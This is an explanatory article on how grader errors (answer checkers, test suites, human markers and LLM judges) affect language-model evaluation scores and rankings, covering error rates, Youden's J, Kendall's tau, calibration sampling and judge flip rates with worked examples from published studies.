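# How much grader noise an evaluation can tolerate before model rankings change

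## What a grader is and how its errors reach a ranking

An evaluation runs a language model on a set of questions or tasks and scores its outputs. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, leaderboards rank models by them, and product teams use them to choose between versions. The *grader* is whatever scores an output. It can be a program that compares an answer with a key, a person with a marking scheme, or another language model. All graders make errors. Depending on the pattern of errors, the order of the models can stay the same even when one verdict in ten is wrong, or far fewer errors can put the wrong model first.

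### Programs, people and models as graders

In mathematics the grader is usually an answer checker, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a key. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a typical failure, in which a model gave a probability as 0.028672, the key read 448/15625, and the checker rejected the answer although the two numbers are equal. *TinyV* (2025) includes a case where a checker may mark a correct "f(x)=2x" wrong because the key has spaces between the symbols.

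For code, the grader is a test suite. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and counts an issue as solved if the model's patch passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so many valid solutions fail. Tests can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the code had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

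People grade work that no program can check, and they take shortcuts. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and let factual errors through. Human graders also disagree with one another. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five experienced markers scored the same physics essays. The rank correlation between pairs of markers averaged 0.054, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

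A *judge* is a grader that is itself a language model. Judges can read free text, but they often accept answers they should reject. In one case from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards*, the problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. The model copied out a different sum and finished with empty answer boxes, and the judge marked it correct. Judges also respond to things unrelated to quality. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two answers, then swapped the answers' positions. MiniMax-M2.7, a strong judge, changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

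Any of these graders can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader used this way is called a *verifier*, and the model being trained is called the *policy*.

### From verdicts to error rates

A grader's verdict is an error if it differs from the *reference label*, the verdict that the evaluator treats as correct, usually after careful human review. A *calibration set* is a collection of outputs that have both a reference label and a grader's verdict. Where people disagree as much as the Durham markers did, the reference label is itself unreliable. The reference label also depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false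 positive if the evaluation is meant to reward valid reasoning.

The *positive* verdict is the one being counted: "correct" in a test of ability, "harmful" in most safety tests. In the examples that follow it means "correct", except in the safety case at the end. The *true score* is the share of outputs that deserve the positive verdict, and the *observed score* is the share to which the grader gives it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 800 of them correctly, and the grader gets a tenth of each group wrong:

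| | Marked correct | Marked incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 720 (true positives) | 80 (false negatives) | 800 |
| Truly incorrect | 20 (false positives) | 180 (true negatives) | 200 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of truly incorrect outputs that the grader marks correct, here 20/200, or 10%. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of truly correct outputs that it marks incorrect, here 80/800, also 10%. *Sensitivity* is 1 − FNR, or 90%, and many papers also use *specificity*, which is 1 − FPR. *Youden's J* combines the two error rates in one number:

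J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Here J is 0.8. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that marks everything correct has an FPR of 1 and an FNR of 0, so its J is 0 and its verdicts carry no information. A grader that is wrong more often than chance has a negative J.

Error rates depend on the denominator, and papers do not always use the same one. On 500 mathematics problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* reports a judge's 168 false positives and 81 false negatives as 33.6% and 16.2%, dividing both by all 500 answers. Dividing by the incorrect answers alone gives an FPR of at least 40%, and dividing by the correct ones alone gives an FNR of at least 24%. However the 500 answers split into correct and incorrect, the judge's J cannot exceed 0.04, which means it was close to useless on this set.

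### The observed score

The table already contains the formula that links the two scores. Write T for the true score. A share T of the outputs is correct, and the grader accepts a fraction 1 − FNR of them. The remaining share, 1 − T, is incorrect, and the grader accepts a fraction FPR of that. Adding the two gives

observed score = (1 − FNR) × T + FPR × (1 − T)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in T gives

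observed score = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × T = FPR + J × T

With a true score of 0.80 and error rates of 10%, the observed score is 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.74, which matches the 740 in the bottom row.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same relation to show whether a score will be too high or too low. False negatives occur only on correct answers, so they affect good models most, while false positives affect bad models most. The two errors cancel when a model's true score is FPR / (FPR + FNR). For a judge with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%, they cancel at 0.75, so the judge scores models below that point too high and models above it too low. When the two rates are equal, the errors cancel at 0.5, so a grader that misjudges 10% of both correct and incorrect answers still gives the right score to a model whose true score is 0.5.

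For a ranking, the useful step is to subtract. If models A and B face the same error rates, the FPR term drops out:

observed gap = J × true gap

A true lead of 5 points shrinks to 4 when J is 0.8, and it keeps its sign as long as J is above zero. Errors that affect all models alike therefore shrink the gaps between scores without reordering the models, at least when there are enough questions for luck to average out. On a test of realistic length, chance can more easily reverse the smaller gap.

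### Random or systematic, shared or unequal

The step from scores to gaps requires the grader's error rates to be the same for both models. Whether they are depends on where the errors come from.

A *random error* is one whose chance depends only on the true label. A rater who presses the wrong button one time in fifty, whatever the output, makes random errors. A *systematic error* is tied to some other property of the question or the output, such as its length, format or topic. The checker that rejects decimals when the answer key holds a fraction makes systematic errors. It makes the same errors every time, so its *flip rate*, the share of verdicts that change when the same grader scores the same outputs again, is zero even though some of its verdicts are wrong.

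Grader error is also either *non-differential*, meaning that its rates are the same for all the models being compared, or *differential*, meaning that they are not. Random error, as defined here, is always non-differential, because its probability does not depend on which model wrote the output. Systematic error can be either. For example, a checker might reject correct answers written as decimals when the key has fractions. If every model writes 20% of its correct answers that way, the checker has an FNR of 20% for all of them and their order does not change. If one model does so in 20% of its correct answers and another in 2%, the same rule puts the first model at a large disadvantage.

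In real test suites, error rates can differ between models. When Yu and colleagues added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and the runner-up from 77.40% to 65.40%. The runner-up took first place and the old leader dropped to fifth. If the stronger tests are correct and the old ones rejected nothing valid, the formula gives the old tests an FPR of about 44% for the leader's patches and 35% for the runner-up's. Treating the stronger tests as correct is generous, because a language model helped to write them and they have errors of their own. The 62.20% is therefore better read as a second observed score than as the true one.

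A judge's own ability can make its errors unequal across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models' own answers as the key for grading other models, and each judge underrated models more accurate than itself because it could not credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong. Even small differences in error rates can reverse a comparison. In an example from Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge that is 3 percentage points less sensitive to a new version's outputs turns a true gain of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against assuming that a grader's error rates measured on one model will hold for the next, because the rates can depend on what the grader reads.

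### Right scores, wrong order

A ranking depends only on the differences between scores, so the grader with more accurate scores doesn't always produce the more accurate ranking. Suppose two graders score the same four models. The first rejects 10% of each model's correct answers and accepts 10% of its wrong ones. The second makes no errors except rejecting 6% of model A's correct answers.

| Model | True score | Even grader | Lopsided grader |
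|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.740 | 0.752 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.724 | 0.780 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.708 | 0.760 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.580 | 0.600 |

The even grader misses every score by 2 to 6 points but still ranks the models correctly. The lopsided grader scores three of the four models exactly right, but it scores the best model too low by less than 5 points, which is enough to drop that model to third.

*Kendall's tau* puts a number on the damage. It goes through every pair of models and asks whether two rankings agree on which of the pair is better. Four models make six pairs. With C for the number of pairs on which the rankings agree and D for the number on which they disagree,

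tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

The even grader agrees with the true order on all six pairs, so its tau is 1. The lopsided grader reverses A with B and A with C, so its tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. A complete reversal gives −1. Ties need a small correction, because a tied pair neither agrees nor disagrees. Tau-b, which *LexRubric* (2026) sets out, replaces the denominator with √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)), where T₁ and T₂ count the pairs tied in only the first or only the second ranking. Ties occur at the top of leaderboards. When *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to an earlier SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the top two agents went from 55% and 54.2% to 53.6% each. If one such tie is the only change in a ranking of four models, tau-b is 0.91.

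Yeadon and colleagues found the same separation when language models marked physics answers. Giving a committee of five models a deliberately wrong solution to mark against raised its average error from 12.7% of the available marks (with no solution) to 31.6%, but lowered its rank correlation with the human marks only from 0.849 to 0.772. They also describe the opposite case, in which five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks and a marker awards those same marks in reverse order, so the mean and spread are correct but the ranking is backwards.

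### Tolerance belongs to a conclusion

An evaluation therefore has no single tolerance for grader error. *Tolerance* is the largest grader error at which a stated conclusion still holds with a stated probability, so the conclusion has to be chosen first. In the four-model example, suppose the grader's only errors are rejections of A's correct answers, and the test is long enough to ignore luck. "A is first" fails once the FNR for A passes 2.5%, "A beats C" once it passes 5%, and "A beats D" once it passes 25%. If the errors are instead spread evenly over all models, with equal FPR and FNR, all three conclusions hold at any rate below 50%, but "A scores at least 0.75" fails once the rate passes 8.3%. On a test of ordinary length, luck lowers the tolerances for the conclusions about order, which is why the definition includes a probability. One can calculate a tolerance in this way or find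 it with a *noise sweep*, an experiment that adds grader errors at rising rates and records when the ranking changes.

In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored nine models on 178 requests that scientists had sent to an AI service. They used a ten-point scale on which 8 means that a specialist would accept the work with minor edits. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.955 (a measure of agreement among rankings that runs from 0 to 1). But two judges put Claude Opus 5 first, while the third put its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first. Two judges scored two models above 8, and the third scored none above it. Any of the three judges can therefore be relied on for the rough order of the models, but the winner and the number of models that are good enough depend on the choice of judge.

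Safety evaluations often set a limit on the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of adversarial prompts (prompts written to make a model misbehave) whose responses a grader marks harmful. Suppose the limit is 5% and a model's true rate is 2%. If the grader marks 5% of harmless responses harmful (its FPR) and 10% of harmful responses harmless (its FNR), the measured ASR is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 6.7%, and the model fails even though its true rate is within the limit. With the same error rates, the grader would still correctly rank this model as safer than one with a true rate of 10%.

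## Measuring how often the grader is wrong

The formulas for observed scores and gaps use the grader's FPR and FNR, which evaluators usually estimate from a calibration set of carefully labelled outputs. "Positive" means "correct" below, except in the safety examples, where it means "harmful" or "unsafe".

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The outputs in the calibration set should come from the models under test, answering questions from the evaluation itself, because a grader can be accurate on one kind of output and poor on another. Gupta and Joshi cite a case from Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which a model that checked answers without an answer key rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A calibration set of only easy problems would have shown almost no false negatives.

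The labeller should not see the grader's verdict. Someone who reads "correct" beside an answer tends to look for reasons to agree, so the estimated error rates will come out too low.

Checking only the outputs that the grader marked correct, which make up the score, saves effort but leaves both the FNR and the FPR unknown. Suppose a reviewer checks all 740 answers that the earlier grader marked correct, out of 1,000, and finds that 20 are wrong. This gives the grader's *precision*, the share of its positive verdicts that are right, which is 97%. The FNR depends on how many of the other 260 answers are correct. It is 0 if none are, 10% if 80 are, and 27% if all are. The FPR could be anything from 7% to 100%, because its denominator includes the wrong answers among those 260.

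Reviewing a random sample of the rejected outputs solves the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* uses this method during training. A second model rechecks a random 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected, and the number it overturns is divided by 0.1 to estimate the total number of false negatives. In the example, a reviewer who checked 26 of the 260 rejections and found 8 correct answers would estimate 80 false negatives and an FNR of 80/800, or 10%. The same weighting works whenever the evaluator knows each output's chance of selection, so the evaluator can label a larger share of the outputs that received the rarer verdict. Using a model as the reviewer is cheap, but its mistakes carry over into the estimate.

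### What 200 labels can tell

Suppose an evaluator labels 200 outputs and gets this table:

| | Grader says correct | Grader says incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled correct | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Labelled incorrect | 12 | 68 | 80 |

The FNR is 12/120, or 10%, and the FPR is 12/80, or 15%, so J is 0.75. The 95% intervals (by Wilson's method, which behaves well for small counts) run from 5.8% to 16.7% for the FNR and from 8.8% to 24.4% for the FPR. For J, the two sampling errors add up:

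standard error of J = √(FPR × (1 − FPR)/80 + FNR × (1 − FNR)/120) = 0.048

The interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate runs from 0.66 to 0.84. With this grader, a true lead of 5 points might appear as 3.3 to 4.2 points, not counting random variation from the choice of test questions. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels.

The number of labels in the rarer class limits how precisely the grader's error rates can be estimated. In a safety test where 5% of responses are harmful, 200 random labels include about 10 harmful responses. If the grader misses one of them, the estimated FNR is 10%, but the interval runs from 2% to 40%. Even a grader that accepted none of the 80 wrong answers above could plausibly have an FPR of 4%.

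These intervals also assume that the 200 checks are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xin (2026) of a mathematics checker's failures on groups of eight answers to the same question. The failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 would mean that answers to one question fail independently and 1 that they fail together. Shared difficulty may explain part of this correlation. If the 200 outputs were eight answers to each of 25 questions, the same correlation would mean they gave only about as much information as 42 independent labels, and the interval on J would widen to 0.54–0.96. Labeling one answer to each of 200 questions is better.

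### Why agreement and correlation mislead

Many papers report raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match the label, which is 88% in the example. But agreement depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the grader. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained safety violations. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 of the 917 other responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B agrees with the labels more often, 89.5% of the time against 84.7% for A. A judge that never flagged anything would agree 91.7% of the time, even though its verdicts would carry no information.

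The two judges rank in the opposite order on J, with A at 0.61 and B at 0.49. The observed gap between two models is J times the true gap, so A preserves more of any difference between them. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J but on a more familiar scale.

Other popular summaries also change with the mix of positive and negative outputs. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and its formula leaves out true negatives. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and a grader with an FPR and an FNR of 10% has a kappa of 0.80 when half the outputs are positive but only 0.43 when 5% are. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which an evaluator picks one of three judges and uses it to rank five models. Evaluators using balanced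 accuracy picked the best judge for ranking 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, so many judges were worse than guessing. The advantage of balanced accuracy might be different among judges that people would seriously consider.

On a short test, J also omits the chance variation that false positives add to every score. On the counts above, judge A shows gaps 25% larger than judge B does, but the random variation in A's scores is also 24% larger. The two judges are about equally good at telling which model is safer when violation rates are near 8%, and B is slightly better when they are near 2%. When positives are rare, a low FPR matters more than its weight in J.

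A single correlation with human scores can also hide how poorly a grader does on items where people agree. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan et al., 2025) shows that when many items have uncertain human labels, a grader can appear to match the human majority as well as people match one another, even though it falls well below them on the items where they agree. Elangovan et al. therefore advise splitting the items by how much the human labels vary.

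### Error rates by kind of grader

Rule-based mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on a strong open model's answers to problems from four training datasets. The checkers rejected between 5% and 22% of correct answers, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, they rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. They also rejected a larger share of correct answers as the model writing them got stronger.

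High precision doesn't guarantee a low FPR. If 80% of answers are correct, a checker with 99% precision that accepts 88% of the correct ones still accepts 3.6% of the wrong ones.

Of 226,000 answers that such checkers rejected, TinyV found that 38.5% were correct. This widely repeated figure isn't an FNR, because it is a share of the rejected answers rather than of the correct ones. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, 80 of the 260 rejected answers (31%) were correct, but the FNR was only 10%.

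Test suites for code mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi collect the evidence. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80 times as many tests. The largest drop in pass rates was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model was allowed. Zhang (2026) found that the original tests of MBPP, another set of short problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, which would roughly halve the rate. Rajan (2026) searched for known-wrong patches that passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. This figure is the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong patch, and ordinary patches might be wrongly accepted much less often. Tests can also be too strict. In the same study, 61.9% of the replacement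 tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Judges err mostly by accepting what they should reject. On MATH-500, the 500-problem set mentioned earlier, the judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* made about twice as many false positives as false negatives (33.6% and 16.2% of all answers), while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 correct ones. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives the judge's percentages without their denominator, so a reader could easily mistake them for an FPR and an FNR. The bias was stronger in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), where judges checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their FNR was below 4%, their FPR was above 75%, and J was below 0.25.

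*Judging the Judges* (2024) offers a simple model of this leniency. A judge applies the marking criteria properly with probability P, and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability G. A false positive occurs when the judge guesses "correct" for a wrong output, so the FPR is (1 − P) × G. Likewise, the FNR is (1 − P) × (1 − G). The two rates sum to 1 − P, so J equals P, and G is FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is also the true score at which the two kinds of error cancel. The grader in the 200-label example behaves as if it marked 75% of outputs properly and guessed on the rest, saying "correct" for 60% of those guesses. The judges in *Beyond Consensus* would say "correct" for about 95% or more of their guesses.

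The tendency has exceptions. When Huang and colleagues gave small judges the answer key, the judges had high precision on mathematics, but one rejected 22% to 28% of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, although the wrong answers it was tested on were synthetic.

In safety tests where "harmful" is the positive verdict, a lenient judge produces false negatives instead of false positives. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar, one of the three lenient judges, also had a safety filter that often refused to judge responses containing violations. An evaluator who drops these refusals removes mostly positives, and the error rates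 then cover only the responses that Fanar judged.

### When the reference labels are wrong or contested

All these rates are calculated as if the reference labels were correct. Even a low rate of labelling errors can distort them a lot when one class is much larger than the other. Suppose a perfect grader scores 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, and the human labels are wrong 5% of the time. The labellers mark 40 correct answers incorrect and 10 incorrect answers correct. Of the 230 answers labelled incorrect, the perfect grader accepts 40, so its apparent FPR is 17%. Its apparent FNR is 1.3%.

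Errors of this size occur in real data. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of HumanEval solutions and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of graded reasoning steps. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce their reference labels and checked 1,000 of them against two human annotators. The kappa was high, at 0.93, but some of the measured errors remain in doubt.

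Rechecking every output where the grader and the label disagree removes the errors in the example above, but it biases the estimated error rates downward because it misses outputs where the grader and the labeller made the same mistake. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well shows how large this bias is.

Poor labels can also make a grader look better than people. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied ratings of classroom teaching, a task on which even experts are unreliable. One family of models achieved "super-human" results on the standard metrics, but methods that account for unreliable labels revealed spurious correlations, along with racial biases in both the models and the human raters.

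Some outputs have no single right label. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on how one reads it and on what "toxic" covers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that the usual practice of making raters choose one answer distorts the comparison between judges. Suppose 40% of people consider a comment toxic, 30% consider it harmless, and 30% think either label is reasonable. If the last group answers "harmless" when forced to choose, only 40% say "toxic" and the majority label is "harmless". A judge with the same distribution of opinions that answers "toxic" when in doubt will say "toxic" 70% of the time. Comparing the judge with the calibration set then shows an error, even though the judge and the raters see the comment in the same way.

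Guerdan and colleagues compared forced choices, in which raters pick one answer, with *response sets*, in which they select every answer they consider reasonable, across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. On a toxicity task, forced choice ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions. Collecting more forced-choice ratings would not have helped, because, as they prove, response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task has an option for every combination of answers, such as a "maybe" for comments that could be either.

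The result depends on accepting response sets as the standard, though this hardly matters for arithmetic. An evaluator who wants to match people's forced choices has no reason to switch to response sets. But most evaluators want to know whether content is toxic under some stated rule, and they can apply that rule to a response set, for instance by counting a comment as toxic if any reasonable reading makes it so.

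### Planting known faults

An evaluator can create errors instead of finding and labelling them, by taking outputs known to be correct, inserting one fault in each, and counting how many the grader catches. Because the evaluator inserted the fault, the label is hardly in doubt. The evaluator can also test any number of serious errors that rarely occur naturally.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) did this with software agents that work in electronic health records. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies from 193 verified runs. Each copy had one error, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six judges then scored the faulty runs and the originals separately.

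Judges that saw only the agent's final answer caught 89% of the most dangerous faults, but they also flagged 56% of the correct original runs. Ghafouri therefore reports *paired discrimination*, the rate of flags on faulty runs minus the rate on their correct originals. With "unsafe" as the positive verdict, this is sensitivity minus FPR, which is J. For faults that left the final answer unchanged, it was close to zero (−0.01) because the judges read the same text in both cases. When the judges could also see the agent's actions and the data returned by the record system, paired discrimination rose to 0.81 and false alarms fell to 7%. The benchmark's own grader missed one type of fault entirely, accepting all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check.

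A planted-fault test can also include harmless changes, to check whether a grader reacts to any edit or rejects correct work in an unfamiliar form. Gupta and Joshi describe another audit by Xin, who rewrote correct mathematical answers in equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of popular checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The audit also found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, a false positive that random sampling could easily miss.

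The weakness of planting errors is that the evaluator chooses the mix. If a grader catches 90% of wrong doses and 40% of misreported values, its overall catch rate depends on how often agents make each error, and estimating that again requires a labelled sample of ordinary outputs. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones.

### Estimating error rates without labels

Labels are expensive, so it is useful to estimate graders' error rates by comparing several graders with one another. Dawid and Skene's (1979) method starts with the majority vote as a provisional label and estimates each grader's error rates against it. It then recomputes the labels, giving more weight to the more accurate graders, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

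For three graders with yes-or-no verdicts, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* gives a direct solution. It rests on *conditional independence*: among truly correct outputs, one grader's mistake says nothing about whether another grader errs too, and the same holds among incorrect outputs. Any tendency of two graders to agree must then come from the fact that both track the truth. With T for the true score,

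covariance of A and B = T × (1 − T) × J of A × J of B

The other two pairs give equations of the same form. Multiplying the A–B and A–C covariances and dividing by the B–C covariance gives T × (1 − T) × (J of A)². A similar equation for all three graders together gives T, provided every J is above zero. Each grader's FPR is then its observed score minus J × T.

The method needs at least three graders. Three graders can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose shares must sum to 1, so the data contain seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: T and two error rates for each grader. Two graders give only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Even with three graders, estimating the unknowns uses all seven numbers, so none are left to test the assumption of independence.

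If the assumption is false, the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose the true score is 0.6 and that grader A misjudges 10% of both correct and incorrect outputs, B 20% and C 25%. If A and B err independently, they are both wrong on 2% of outputs. Suppose instead that they share a blind spot and are both wrong on 6%, with their individual error rates unchanged:

| Grader | True J | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if A and B share errors |
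|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The formula counts the mistakes that A and B share as evidence that both are accurate. It estimates A's error rates at 3.8% instead of 10%, and it underestimates the accuracy of C, the only grader whose errors are independent of the others'.

Language-model judges often make the same errors. When Yang and colleagues built juries from a single Qwen3 model, the votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, and for the stronger MiniMax models the correlation was still 0.66 to 0.71. Using different models only partly solves this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that panels of 5 to 17 judges reached the wrong majority vote on 19% to 37%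 of items across five benchmarks. They warn that a panel can look confident because its members share the same bias.

Human labels on a modest random sample of outputs give a more reliable estimate of the true score than a panel of three judges. In simulations in *Transport-Safe Evaluation*, the panel's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent on each other. With human labels on a random 10% of outputs, the average error stayed below 1 point throughout. The paper therefore recommends a random human audit by default wherever the budget allows, with the judge panel as a secondary check.

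## Re-running the grader and replacing it with another

An evaluator can test a grader without reference labels by running it again on the same outputs or by giving those outputs to a different grader. If an output has one right verdict and two verdicts on it differ, at least one of them is wrong. The average error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate, so a grader that changes 10% of its verdicts between two runs gets at least 5% wrong on average. Neither check shows how high the error rate could be, because a grader can repeat an error on every run and two graders can make the same error.

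### Running the same judge again

To get repeatable verdicts, evaluators usually fix the judge's version and set its temperature (how randomly it picks each word) to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much variation remains. Ten candidate models answered each benchmark's prompts once. Four judges, all running on Google's cloud platform, then scored the stored answers ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares a candidate's answer with one from a fixed older model and declares a win, a loss or a tie. The candidates' win rates determine the ranking.

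| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The flip rate here is the share of run pairs that gave different verdicts on the same comparison, averaged over all comparisons. The flips are concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, compared with 50% if each verdict were a coin toss. Ayyagari thinks most of these comparisons are close calls and suspects that tiny rounding differences in cloud computation change the verdicts, but did not test the cause. The platform may have returned some stored verdicts instead of new ones. If so, the true flip rates are higher, and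 Haiku's steadiness may be partly an artefact.

Gemini's flips hardly affected the ranking it produced. Its top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs, and no candidate went from beating the older model to losing to it. Further down, two Llama models with AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% swapped places in four of the ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable. On Arena-Hard, its top three differed in 51% to 62% of pairs of runs, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

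Haiku's top five on Arena-Hard also changed in at least 36% of pairs of runs, although only about one verdict in 770 flipped. The fifth- and sixth-place candidates were almost tied, so a few flips were enough to swap them.

### The noise budget

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, was more pessimistic. Two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that pair. Yagubyan therefore gives a 100-question test a "noise budget" of 13.6, meaning that about 13.6 outcomes should be expected to change if the test is run again, and infers that gaps of up to 10 points between models ranked next to each other could reverse. Yagubyan proposes repeating each comparison about 11 times and taking the majority verdict.

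Yagubyan's design accounts for part of the difference from Ayyagari's results. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers as a stress test (the judges gave the two sides average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10) and used a temperature of 1. At temperature zero the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so a judge's reaction to the order could also cause flips. The two papers also define a flip differently. Yagubyan counts departures from the majority verdict, while Ayyagari counts disagreements between pairs of runs. If a judge's verdicts on a pair of answers split 30–70, the flip rate is 30% on the first definition and 42% on the second. On Ayyagari's definition, Yagubyan's 13.6% would be somewhere between 14% and 24%, so comparing the headline figures understates the difference between the judges in the two studies.

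The noise budget also counts every flip as if it damaged the ranking, when many flips cancel out. Some give a model an extra win and others take one away. Suppose a judge compares two models with the same baseline on n prompts, and F is its flip rate. Two runs of one verdict differ with probability F, so the variance of that verdict is at most F/2. The gap between the models involves two verdicts per prompt. If flips on different prompts are independent, then

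standard deviation of the gap from re-running ≤ √(F/n)

For Gemini on Arena-Hard this is √(0.0494/500), or 1.0 percentage point. For Yagubyan's judges on 100 questions it is 3.7 to 4.9 points. With those judges, a lead that averages 10 points over many runs would reverse in at most about 2% of single runs, and a lead of 5 points in roughly 9% to 15%. So the 10-point warning is about an extreme case, even for a short test made up entirely of close calls. On 500 ordinary prompts with a judge like Gemini, a 10-point lead is ten standard deviations, so re-running the judge will not reverse it.

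### Prompts usually matter more than repeats

Every benchmark uses a limited sample of the prompts it could have used, and a different sample would give different scores. To see how much this matters, Ayyagari drew new sets of prompts at random from each benchmark, with repetition, and picked one of the ten judge runs for each prompt. After 20,000 such draws, Ayyagari called two neighbouring models indistinguishable if the higher one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of them. A ranking of ten models has nine pairs of neighbours. With Gemini as judge, the numbers of indistinguishable pairs were:

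| Benchmark | Only the prompts vary | Only the judge's run varies | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Across all the judges and both benchmarks, run-to-run variation added at most one pair of neighbouring models to those that the choice of prompts had already made indistinguishable. The counts depend on how close these ten models are, and a field with wider gaps would have fewer ties.

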